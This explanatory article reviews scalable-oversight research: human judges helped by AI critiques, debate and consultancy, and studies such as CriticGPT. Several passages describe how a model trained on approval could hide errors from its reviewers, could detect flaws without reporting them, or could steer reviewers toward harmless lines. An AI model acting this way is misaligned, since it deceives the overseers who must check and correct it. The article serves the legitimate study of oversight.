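# What experiments with AI-assisted human judges show about why AI outputs are hard to evaluate

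## Why an output can be hard to evaluate, and how experiments test it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where people cannot easily tell good work from bad. It became a research topic largely because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever they rated highly. If the raters keep missing a certain kind of mistake, the training does not discourage it.

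One response is to give raters help from AI. Since 2020, researchers have had human judges work with a model that writes critiques, with two debaters who argue for opposite answers, or with a chat assistant, and have measured whether the judges get more answers right. They often do. The gains are harder to interpret, because people fail to evaluate things for different reasons, and help with one may do nothing about another. Most of the gains may come from saving judges effort and supplying facts they did not have. That would be useful, but it would not show how well judges do when a capable model tries to deceive them, or on questions that people disagree about or that no expert can answer.

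### Five gaps

Suppose an AI model reads the medical record of a 78-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat and recommends a blood thinner and a dose. Someone has to decide whether to accept the recommendation.

Suppose the judge is the patient's own doctor, who has ten minutes to review a record of hundreds of pages. A kidney test in the record shows that the patient's body will clear the drug too slowly for that dose. With a free afternoon, the doctor would find the test and understand it. This is an effort gap, which means the judge could settle the question alone with more time and attention.

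If the judge is instead the patient's son, he may have all afternoon to read the whole record and still not understand what the kidney result means, though a cardiologist would spot the problem at once. This is an unfamiliarity gap, where the judge lacks knowledge or access that other people have. The definition includes access because a cardiologist who wasn't allowed to open the record couldn't spot the problem either.

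An adversarial gap arises when whoever produces the output or the assistance selects what the judge sees in a way that leads the judge to err. The recommendation might cite three trials that favour the drug, omit a fourth, and leave out the kidney test. A salesman could do this on purpose, but a model trained on doctors' approval could also come to do it without any intent, if doctors had more often approved recommendations that left such things out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "optimisation pressure" for this effect, in which training on human approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

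Even when everyone has the facts, an answer can be hard to evaluate because people disagree, or are undecided, about what would make it good. This is a value gap, and no further fact settles it. For example, the woman and her daughter both know how much the drug lowers her risk of a stroke and how much it raises her risk of a serious bleed, but the woman fears the stroke more and her daughter fears the bleed more.

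Last, the model may recommend a combination of drugs that nobody has tried, based on a pattern across millions of records that no cardiologist can follow. This is a beyond-expert gap, because no human can directly determine whether the recommendation is right, however much expertise or time they have. People might still find out indirectly by running a trial.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) divides the problem differently, giving four reasons why people answer questions wrongly: they have cognitive and ethical biases, they lack domain knowledge, they have limited capacity to think a question through, and some right answers depend on the customs of a particular community. Missing knowledge and limited capacity correspond closely to the unfamiliarity and effort gaps. Biases contribute to more than one gap, since they make a hurried judge worse and give a misleading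 adviser something to exploit. Irving and Askell expected some disagreement about good and bad actions to persist even if people had all the knowledge and time they wanted, which is the value gap.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear evaluation criteria. A fuzzy task need not involve a value gap, though fuzziness and value gaps are easily confused. For example, whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy question in their sense, because nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer correct, yet people agree on the answer.

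### How the gaps combine

Few real cases show only one gap. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment on court cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responded. Participants checked whether each of 12 cases met a list of requirements, with a ten-minute limit per case, and only one group saw an AI model's recommendations and citations. The time limit points to an effort gap, but unfamiliarity also played some part. Court staff usually need about four minutes per case, and the researchers allowed ten because their participants were inexperienced. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which made slow participants' judgments more lenient.

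The adversarial gap tends to grow with the others. Leaving out the kidney test misleads a doctor who has ten minutes, but not one who has an afternoon. It misleads the son even if he finds the test. Bowkis and colleagues note that reviewers under pressure to get through a lot of AI-written research are more likely to miss mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suggest in *FindTheFlaws* (2025) that harder questions make judges less certain, so they rely more on mental shortcuts such as trusting fluent writing. Even a value gap helps someone who wants to mislead, because he can pick whichever standard makes his answer look good.

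Experiments that include deliberate deception are harder to interpret because help that gives the judge time or knowledge also makes the judge harder to fool. When assisted judges do better against a dishonest adviser, the assistance may have exposed the deception, or it may only have eased the shortage of time or knowledge that the deception relied on.

### Four experimental designs

In critique assistance, a model writes comments that point out flaws in an output, and the judge reads them alongside the output and decides which to accept. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues gave people a text, a question about it, and a short summary answering the question. Everyone had to write as many criticisms of the summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques from a model, which they could accept with a click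 or edit. The researchers counted the flaws people reported and had them rate the summary from 1 to 7. Other studies of critiques score the judge's final verdict on whether the output is right.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate. Two debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then reads the exchange and names a winner. Each debater tries only to win. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the medical case, if one debater defends the dose, the other can quote the kidney result, and the judge then needs to understand one number instead of the whole record. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers, and even to be able to agree, but experiments usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and score how often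 the judge picks the right one.

The theoretical case for debate uses an analogy with computational complexity, in which the judge is a fast algorithm H that returns true or false. Alone, the judge can compute only H(q) for a question q. If a model supplies an answer x, the judge can handle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is true", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can then reply with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true". With enough turns and perfect play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long they take.

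A counting problem shows how this works. Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a million, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, and so on. After about twenty rounds a single number remains, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime, without counting any primes. The result covers questions where the judge can check any single step but there are too many steps to check them all, which is an extreme effort gap. It assumes that the judge gets each step right, and Irving and colleagues worried that people might not, because people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe.

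In 2018 no AI system was good enough at most tasks to know better than its judge. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed letting debaters read material that the judge could not see, so that their advantage would come from having more information rather than from thinking better. Much of the later work relies on this information asymmetry. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models in place of human judges. They compared tasks where an article was hidden from the judge with tasks where both sides had the same material and the debaters were more able. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid nothing from their human judges and relied on a strong model debating subjects that few of them would know.

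Consultancy is the usual baseline for debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had a judge question a single adviser who could read a story that the judge could not. They assigned the adviser the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, and the adviser tried to persuade the judge of it either way. For fairness, they gave the adviser twice the space per turn that each debater had. As in debate, the judge decided when to stop and which answer to pick, and the score was the judge's accuracy. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge cannot trust the one expert and no opponent objects. Assuming that the adviser is wrong half the time is harsh, and Kenton and colleagues, who also ran open consultancy, where the adviser argues for the answer it prefers, thought the assumption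 probably made consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

Sandwiching is so named because the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than the experts who check the result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, give the example of people without medical training who try to get reliable medical advice from a language model. They may question the model however they like, but they may not consult clinicians or medical texts. Only at the end do clinicians judge how well the group did. Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version, in which participants could only chat with the model and existing answers to multiple-choice questions replaced the experts. The participants chose the final answers, and the researchers compared their accuracy with that of the participants alone and of the model alone.

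### QuALITY, a shared reading test

Several of these studies take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about long English texts, most of them old science fiction stories. A typical story has about 5,000 words and takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Hired writers wrote the questions after reading the whole text. Other people then answered them with no time limit, and the majority answer became the correct one.

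To find the hard questions, Pang and colleagues also gave each question to five people, who had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. For about half of the questions, most of the five answered incorrectly. Debate researchers favour this subset.

The same questions can produce different gaps. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the story but gave them only five minutes, which creates an effort gap. Michael and colleagues showed the story to the debaters but not the judge, which creates an unfamiliarity gap. The questions leave little room for a value gap, because Pang and colleagues discarded the 12% that most readers found ambiguous or on which no answer won a majority. The official answers are imperfect too. When three new readers took their time over a sample of the questions, their majority vote matched the official answer 93.5% of the time,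 and 89.1% of the time on the hard ones, so a judge who never sees the story should not be expected to reach 100%.

### Where the correct answers come from

To score judges, researchers need an answer key, meaning the labels they take as correct. Irving and Askell noted early on that debate is meant to help with questions that have no other source of truth, so nobody can tell whether a debate on such a question produced the right answer. They advised starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer, the judge does not, and the false answer is still plausible.

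Nearly everyone has followed that advice, which limits what the experiments can test. If the answer key comes from people who read the whole story, a judge could close the gap by reading it too, and if it comes from specialists, a specialist could have done the judge's job. The experiments therefore usually test an effort gap or an unfamiliarity gap. For example, Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known technology. One pair was about whether the United States in the 1970s had a market for supersonic aircraft to restrict or was only exploring the idea. A historian would know which statement was true, even if the judges had no idea.

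Many researchers have also added an adversarial gap by telling a debater or adviser to defend a wrong answer. They cannot add a value gap in the same way, because a question that divides people on principle has no answer key. Questions in a beyond-expert gap do have correct answers, but no expert can write the key. Bowkis and colleagues, who are concerned with research that may one day exceed what human reviewers can evaluate, propose the same kind of substitute: tasks that experts find easy and others find hard, or finished research projects whose results the model has not seen.

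A few kinds of answer key do not depend on a better-informed reader, and one is a record of planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues could not tell at first whether people who reported more flaws were finding real ones or accepting bad critiques. They asked the writers of deliberately misleading summaries to record the flaw each had planted, then checked whether the judges found it. Because this key comes from the writer, it would in principle work even for a flaw that no reader could detect, but it does not cover flaws that nobody planted.

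Computers can also supply an answer key. Unit tests run code and compare its results with the expected ones, but people have to write the tests and may miss cases. Software can verify every step of a formal proof, even one too long or strange for any mathematician to follow. Someone must still decide whether the formal statement captures the intended question. Saunders and colleagues used simple programs as answer keys for some of their tasks, including six-digit addition.

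Later outcomes are the remaining exception. Whether patients who take the new combination of drugs live longer doesn't depend on what the cardiologists thought beforehand, so outcomes can supply a key for some beyond-expert questions. But outcomes are slow, and waiting for them is sometimes too dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with safety assessments of AI systems, where the outcome that exposes a bad assessment could be a catastrophe. None of these keys resolves a value gap. The patient and her daughter will still disagree about whether strokes or bleeds are worse, even after a trial has counted both.

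### What to ask of each experiment

The first thing to establish about an experiment is what the judge lacked, which is often clearer from the design than from the paper's title. A time limit, a hidden text and a specialist subject all make a judge "weaker" than the model, but each requires a different kind of help. The second is where the answer key came from, since this usually shows who, without AI, could have supplied what the judge lacked.

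It also matters whether anyone was trying to mislead the judge, and how hard. A chat assistant that makes honest mistakes, a model told to defend a wrong answer and a model trained to win test a judge in very different ways. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that a model trained to be truthful may argue poorly for a wrong answer, so instructions alone may produce weak deception. Carro and colleagues feared that such training would make their two debaters drift into agreement, so they required each to keep to one line of reasoning throughout. Michael and colleagues recruited people from a university debate team to get the strongest debaters they could.

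The last question is whether the baseline separates checking from deference, which means accepting the model's answer without checking it. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time alone and get an assistant that is right 85% of the time. If they accept all its answers, their accuracy rises by 25 points, which looks like a success compared with their unaided accuracy. But they do no better than the model alone, and their false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accept as right, is 100%. Consultancy guards against the problem by using an adviser who is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%.

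A judge's prior knowledge can also inflate a result, so Kenton and colleagues had judges answer some questions without help, and Carro and colleagues recorded what each judge believed before the debate began. Recchia and colleagues point out that a judge can reach a correct verdict for a bad reason, by rejecting a flawed solution without having found the actual flaw. Such a judge may not keep rejecting flawed solutions when the problems get harder. Recchia's team therefore had experts mark the specific errors in wrong solutions, so that later studies could check whether judges had found them.

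## AI critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large test of AI critiques, using short summaries that each answered a question about a text, such as what an article says about the reliability of earthquake predictions or what a story says about a man's disappearance. The judges had the whole text and no deadline, but working alone they missed almost three quarters of the flaws that other people had planted in the summaries. With a model's critiques to read, they missed a little over half.

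### Training the critique model

To build its critique model, OpenAI first had contractors write questions about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, along with over 6,000 summaries that answered them, and trained a language model to imitate the summaries. The contractors then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and OpenAI used about 15,000 of these critiques to train a new model to both summarize and critique. In a third round, the contractors marked the model's critiques as helpful or unhelpful. The final model could write a summary, estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw, write a critique, and estimate whether a critique would help.

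The same model wrote and criticised the summaries, and it learned to criticise by copying people from the pool of contractors it would later assist. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make their contractors more careful, and they thought it was unlikely to write critiques that no contractor would have written. A model trained this way has little specialist knowledge to offer its judges. If it helps them, it probably does so by saving them work.

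### What the judges found

The team chose long passages, of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words), because they expected assistance to make more difference there. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one a contractor wrote honestly, and one the same contractor wrote to mislead. Each summary was shown with and without the eight critiques, which made six conditions, and six judges who had never seen the text took one condition each. The critiques contained no duplicates and were ranked by the model's estimate of their helpfulness.

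| Measure | Alone | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which judges found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that judges found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the misleading summaries' writers considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Overall, assisted judges reported about 50% more flaws than unassisted judges. Most of their critiques came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they took. They took about as many critiques from the model as unassisted judges found themselves, which implies that assisted judges found only about half as many on their own. The model's critiques seem to have replaced part of the judges' own search as well as adding to it.

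Assisted judges found more flaws at every level of severity, but the largest increase was in minor ones, and most of the model's critiques were about omissions. Every summary leaves something out, so whether an omission counts as a flaw is partly a matter of taste. In one published example, an unassisted judge gave a perfect 7 to a one-sentence answer describing asynchronous programming as one way Python runs several tasks at once. An assisted judge gave it a 5 after accepting a critique that the answer should explain how the technique works, though both judges had read the text correctly. When the contractors ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed with each other only about 75% of the time, no more often than when they ranked summaries. Some of the extra flaws therefore involve a small value gap over how much a summary should include.

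The team had first tried a task closer to the one people do in RLHF, in which judges compared answers and chose the better one. They used the pooled choices of five unassisted people as the answer key. Critiques made the comparisons faster. Human-written critiques also made them significantly more accurate, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. The team dropped the task because it took far more labelling to show any effect. There is therefore good evidence that a critique model helps judges find flaws, but much weaker evidence that it helps them reach better verdicts. Assisted judges did give lower ratings, which is an improvement only if the summaries deserved them.

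### Was this an effort gap?

Most of the evidence suggests that the summaries were fairly easy to judge. Everything a judge needed was in the passage being summarized, and the passages were mostly stories, news and encyclopedia articles that needed no training to understand. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), acknowledges that the task is not difficult for people and takes them only about ten minutes per summary.

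Saunders and colleagues created some of the gap by telling the judges to read only as much of the text as they needed to write their critiques. Reading one of these passages once at 240 words a minute takes six to twelve minutes, not counting the time needed to compare it with the summary and write critiques. Judges who kept to about ten minutes in total must often have skimmed.

In an earlier trial, judges working alone spent 6.27 minutes on a summary and reported 0.74 flaws on average. With eight critiques, they spent 6.26 minutes and reported 1.31 flaws, so the time per reported flaw fell from about eight and a half minutes to under five. With four critiques, they spent 5.82 minutes and reported 1.06 flaws. In another trial, the team highlighted the part of the text that supported each critique. This saved judges a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Simply highlighting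 wording that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time, which suggests that much of the judges' work was finding the right place to look.

A second human reader could also have supplied everything in the model's critiques. Contractors rated human critiques as helpful substantially more often than the model's, and only human critiques clearly improved accuracy in the abandoned comparison task.

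The experiment had no group of unassisted judges told to read every passage in full or twice. If such a group had matched the assisted judges' results, the matter would have been settled. Judges could already take as long as they liked, and the instructions asked them to continue until they had covered every possible critique at least 90% of the time, but they stopped well short of that. A judge who has overlooked a flaw has no particular reason to keep reading, so a gap in effort can persist even when there is plenty of time.

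### The misleading summaries

For the misleading summaries, the team asked contractors for answers that were clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to recognise as wrong. An answer could contradict a hard-to-find part of the text or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook.

One article explained that Azerbaijan's interior ministry prevents crime through its police service and ministry staff. The misleading summary replaced "police service" with "judges". The unassisted judge missed the error, while the assisted judge used a model-written critique that identified it. The assisted judge could check the critique by rereading one sentence.

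The rise from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed, but assisted judges wrote more critiques in total and so reported more invalid ones. The published averages imply about 0.4 invalid critiques per misleading summary with assistance and about 0.2 without.

The critiques helped with a real but mild adversarial gap. Human contractors wrote the misleading summaries, usually planting a single flaw, and they could not see the model's critiques and revise their summaries to get past them. Some of their attempts were crude. Of ten published examples, two misleading summaries were blank, and another called Severus, a character whose motive is to help students, "ambitious and greedy". The critique model also had no incentive to hide flaws. The model learned to write its own summaries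 by imitating people, with no further training to win approval.

The misleading summaries also relied on the effort gap, because their writers were told to make flaws slow to find. A critique that points to the flaw spares the judge that search, so it defeats this kind of deception almost automatically. It might do little against a misleading summary whose flaw is hard to understand even after someone points it out.

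Jan Leike, a co-author of the study, told Filan in *24* (2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he eventually wanted AI systems to plant the flaws, because those flaws would be closer to what AI systems would really do. He preferred planted flaws to tests that rely on experts, who may be wrong or disagree. But the method assumes that the altered version is worse. Filan doubted that this assumption was always safe, because a model able to make bad work look good might also make people believe it had damaged something when it hadn't. Leike replied that a person can check the reason the new version is worse, which is much easier than finding the flaw unaided.

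Assisted judges still missed 55% of the planted flaws. A judge can miss a flaw because none of the eight critiques mentions it or because he doesn't accept the one that does, and the 55% figure doesn't separate these cases. Omissions seem to be especially hard to catch. One misleading summary listed several duties of the Isle of Man Treasury but left out a sentence saying that there were almost 50 in all. Both judges missed the omission. The unassisted judge objected to a sentence about staff numbers, and the assisted judge accepted a critique about something else.

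Much newer models have the same weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them, with no human judges. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Running the same model again found nothing new, but combining different models helped a lot. Eight critiques from one model may therefore be worth less than eight from several. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. A human judge would have had to read about fifty comments per paper to find the seven or so that identified a planted error.

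### Flaws a model detects but does not describe

A critique model can help only with flaws that it describes. It might estimate that the blood thinner recommendation is very probably flawed but write a critique only about its wording, so the doctor learns nothing about the kidney test. To measure how often this kind of thing happens, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of a model: generating an answer (G), discriminating between good and flawed answers (D), and critiquing them (C). To make the three comparable, they scored each ability by how well it picks the better of two answers to the same question.

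1. For G, they took one of the model's answers at random.
2. For D, the model estimated the probability that each of the two answers had a flaw, and they kept the answer with the lower estimate.
3. For C, the model wrote a critique of each answer. A person decided whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and they kept the answer that came out better.

People then compared the answers that each method kept with answers picked at random. G scores 50% by definition. A perfect chooser scores 75%, because it ties half the time, when the random pick is the better answer, and wins the other half. If D scores higher than C, the model's estimates contain information about quality that a person cannot get from its critiques. Using two answers to the same question stops a model from scoring well just by recognising which questions are hard.

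Critiquing can be far easier than answering. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, yet a much stronger model agreed with the verdicts in 95.3% of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues worried about the gap between critiquing (C) and discriminating (D). D beat C on summaries, and the gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing ability. D also beat C on a logic puzzle that required finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions. C did better than D on six-digit addition and a reading test, where a program discarded false critiques. The model could therefore guess at a flaw and have the guess checked, which was not possible for D. Showing a person eight critiques of each summary instead of one improved C, but it still seemed to fall short of D.

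The team also tested the model without human judges on the pairs of honest and misleading summaries, where the right choice does not depend on people noticing flaws. The model picked the honest summary more reliably when it directly estimated whether a summary was flawed than when it relied on the critique it rated most helpful. Writing more critiques improved the second method, but its accuracy seemed to level off below that of the first.

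The gap matters most if a capable model is trying to deceive its judges. Leike told Filan that if the gap is small and one copy of a model hides a flaw in code, another copy asked for a critique would presumably report the flaw. If the gap is large, the second copy could recognise the flaw without reporting it to the judge. Even an honest model may be unable to explain what it detects, just as a person can tell a cat from a dog at a glance without being able to say how.

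A gap between D and C does not prove that the model has found a specific flaw, though. Saunders and colleagues note that the model may recognise a contractor's writing style and have learned that this contractor's summaries tend to be criticised. That explanation works less well for the pairs of honest and misleading summaries, since one contractor wrote both, but the model may be able to spot misleading summaries in other ways, for example when they are blank. Filan also worried that a model trained on human verdicts learns what looks flawed to people, which may differ from what is flawed.

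Later work gives more reason for caution about crediting models with hidden knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small language model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered yes every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. But its score for "yes" relative to "no" was higher for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one about 89% of the time, and moving the cut-off between the two words raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was therefore already in the model's output scores. Saunders and colleagues used such scores for D, so a badly placed cut-off cannot explain their gap. But Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models wrote free answers, ten surface features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as the models'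 internal states did. Some of the gap on summaries could come from similar cues.

Showing judges only the model's estimate of the probability that an answer is flawed, without a critique, would give them nothing to check, so acting on it would mean deferring to the model. Other researchers have tried to improve the critiques. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes training a critique model in two stages, first to detect errors and then to give useful feedback about them. In one of its examples, a model that had completed only the first stage noticed the error but gave such poor advice that the revised answer was also wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied RLHF to critiques of code, where a flaw can be much harder for a person to find than a wrong word in a summary.

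## AI critiques of code

A program can look right but fail only on unusual inputs, or it can misuse a library the reader has never used. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether AI critiques help people review the kind of code ChatGPT writes for users. Their critique model, CriticGPT, caught far more bugs than human reviewers working alone, and reviewers who used it wrote more thorough reviews.

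The reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the main language of the code, and took a median of about fifty minutes per review. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. Assisted contractors started from a review that already contained CriticGPT's comments, each attached to a quoted piece of code. They could keep, edit or delete them and add their own comments.

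### Planting the bugs

To be able to check whether a review had caught a bug, the team paid contractors to add a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written and describe it as if they had found it in a review. In one published example, a function is supposed to make a list of several separate empty lists. The altered version makes one empty list and refers to it several times. The result looks the same at first, but adding an item to any of the lists adds it to all of them.

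The team asked contractors to confirm that a critique model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, and to plant a trickier one if the model caught it every time. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both researchers and models to find. The team also updated the critique model twice during the process, which meant that many of the bugs were tested against an early version of CriticGPT.

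This was a harder adversarial test than the misleading summaries in OpenAI's earlier study, because the people who wrote those summaries never saw the critiques. It was still far easier than a test using code from a model that has learned to win people's approval would be. A person inserted each bug by changing a small part of a short program, and the team kept only the largest block of code from ChatGPT's answer, so the bug came without a reassuring explanation.

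Planted bugs also helped train CriticGPT. It learned through RLHF, which requires people to rate critiques. Critiques of code are hard to rate because the rater has to know whether each alleged bug is real and whether the critique missed a worse one. The contractor who had just planted a bug therefore rated the critiques of that code, since they could recognise the bug in a critique without needing time or expertise.

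Raters mostly agreed on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug. They agreed less on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks, and they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary low-rated answers with no reference bug. Critique models trained without planted bugs did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect the inconsistent ratings were the cause.

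The team used the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique, and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. To review a new program, the system samples 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest total score, which is the reward model's score plus a bonus for each issue raised. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false ones.

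### What the contractors added

Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier rater had noticed. These bugs were less severe and easier to spot than the planted ones.

On these natural bugs, raters preferred assisted contractors' critiques to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time. Assisted contractors were much less likely than unassisted contractors to leave out a clear and severe problem. But they were no less likely to do so than CriticGPT alone, and they caught about as many bugs as it did.

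The contractors mainly helped by reducing false alarms. Unassisted contractors invented the fewest bugs, followed by assisted contractors, CriticGPT, and ordinary ChatGPT. Assisted contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. For a given level of thoroughness, their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the model's own critiques at any setting.

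A contractor who accepted every AI comment would have caught about as many bugs as contractors using the AI did, so deference could explain most of the gain in thoroughness, but not the drop in false alarms. That drop matters for RLHF because an invented bug can lower the rating of good code and teach the model to avoid something harmless.

Other contractors decided which bugs were invented, and they could be wrong. Maja Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, describes the same difficulty with a later OpenAI code reviewer in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Several times, Trębacz dismissed a comment on her own code and found out only after an hour's work that it was right. Some of the comments that contractors deleted may have been right too.

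### Why contractors missed bugs

McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' critiques to find out why the contractors had caught so few bugs, and they give three causes in order of importance. First, contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. Second, they sometimes lacked knowledge a task needed, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Third, some of the planted bugs were hard to spot. The first cause suggests an effort gap, and the second is an unfamiliarity gap. The third could be either, since more time or a specialist's knowledge might help a reviewer find a hard bug.

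This is the most direct evidence that critiques help mainly by saving effort and supplying knowledge, but it is still the researchers' judgement, because they did not vary any of the three causes. They could have required a minimum number of comments, or given each program to someone who knew its libraries, and measured how much of CriticGPT's advantage remained.

Some reviews may also be short because the reviewer noticed fewer problems. A longer list is more likely to include the right bug by luck. The team found that critiques making more claims caught more bugs, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. CriticGPT's advantage may come partly from reporting possible bugs on weaker evidence than a person would.

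In another of the team's experiments, critiques from an early version of the model had no significant effect on judges' accuracy, even though the judges were short of time. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition programming problem, only one of which passed its tests, and had 20 minutes to pick it without running any code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so critiques had plenty of room to help. The team had to sample ChatGPT many times to get any working solutions to such hard problems, but the critique model had only one attempt at each solution and could not find the bugs. A critique saves judges from searching for a bug only if the model has found it. This was also the team's only test of whether judges reached the right verdict, rather than whether they found bugs.

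*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) largely avoided the problem of unfamiliar code by using short programs that any seasoned developer could understand. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 programs and asked 29 developers to review three programs each: one alone, one starting from a review by ChatGPT, and one starting from a review that listed every planted issue and was presented as AI-written. With ChatGPT's review, the developers found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The complete review saved them no time either, because they still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. The developers completed 72 reviews, only 24 per condition, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gain on serious issues. But it suggests that when competent developers review short programs with AI help,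 much of their effort shifts from searching for issues to checking the AI's comments.

The AI reviews also changed where people looked. Developers working alone commented on widely different parts of a program, but when they started from an AI review, they mostly stayed with the places it mentioned. A dishonest critique model could exploit this by commenting on harmless lines. In a workplace trial, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), human reviewers' average number of comments went from 0.31 to 0.28 after an AI review bot was added, a difference that could be chance. However, a count of comments would not reveal a change in where they looked.

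### Second looks at "flawless" answers

OpenAI also tried CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

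Some of this 18-point difference probably comes from selection. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT identifies bad answers better than chance, a second contractor would have marked down more than 6% of the answers it flagged, even without reading its critiques.

Persuasion could explain some of the rest. These answers had no planted flaws, so only the reviewer's opinion established that a problem was real. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the study, acknowledges that contractors sometimes mislabel answers after reading about an invented problem. Tufano and colleagues found that developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, perhaps because most of the issues were valid or because the developers were easy to convince.

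Recchia and colleagues have some evidence of how much a model's argument can sway an expert. They gave clinicians hard medical exam questions with GPT-4's answers and explanations, chosen so that GPT-4 got only 20% right. Partway through, they told the clinicians how badly GPT-4 was doing. The one clinician who answered every question agreed with GPT-4 69.1% of the time before this warning and 57.6% afterwards, and that clinician's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The other nine, who divided the same questions among themselves, showed no significant change. The questions before and after the warning were different, so this is only suggestive, but at least one expert seems to have trusted the model too much before the warning.

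Reviewers of the "flawless" answers did not lower the rating substantially in 76% of cases, so they were not simply deferring to the critiques. For persuasion to explain the whole difference, reviewers would have had to lower the rating substantially because of mistaken critiques nearly one time in five. That seems high for contractors who freely deleted CriticGPT's comments in the main experiment, but the design doesn't rule it out. Showing reviewers false critiques of answers known to be good would directly measure how often such critiques persuade them.

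The assisted ratings are meant for training, but McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on them, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, and warned that a critique model may add consistent biases of its own. If reviewers tend to accept a certain kind of mistaken complaint, a model trained on their ratings will learn to write code that avoids that complaint.

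### From short programs to whole projects

The programs in the CriticGPT study were short, typically a few hundred tokens, and none involved several files. A comment could point to each bug in a single place. In real software, a bug may come from how distant parts of a project interact, and even a correct comment about it may be hard to understand.

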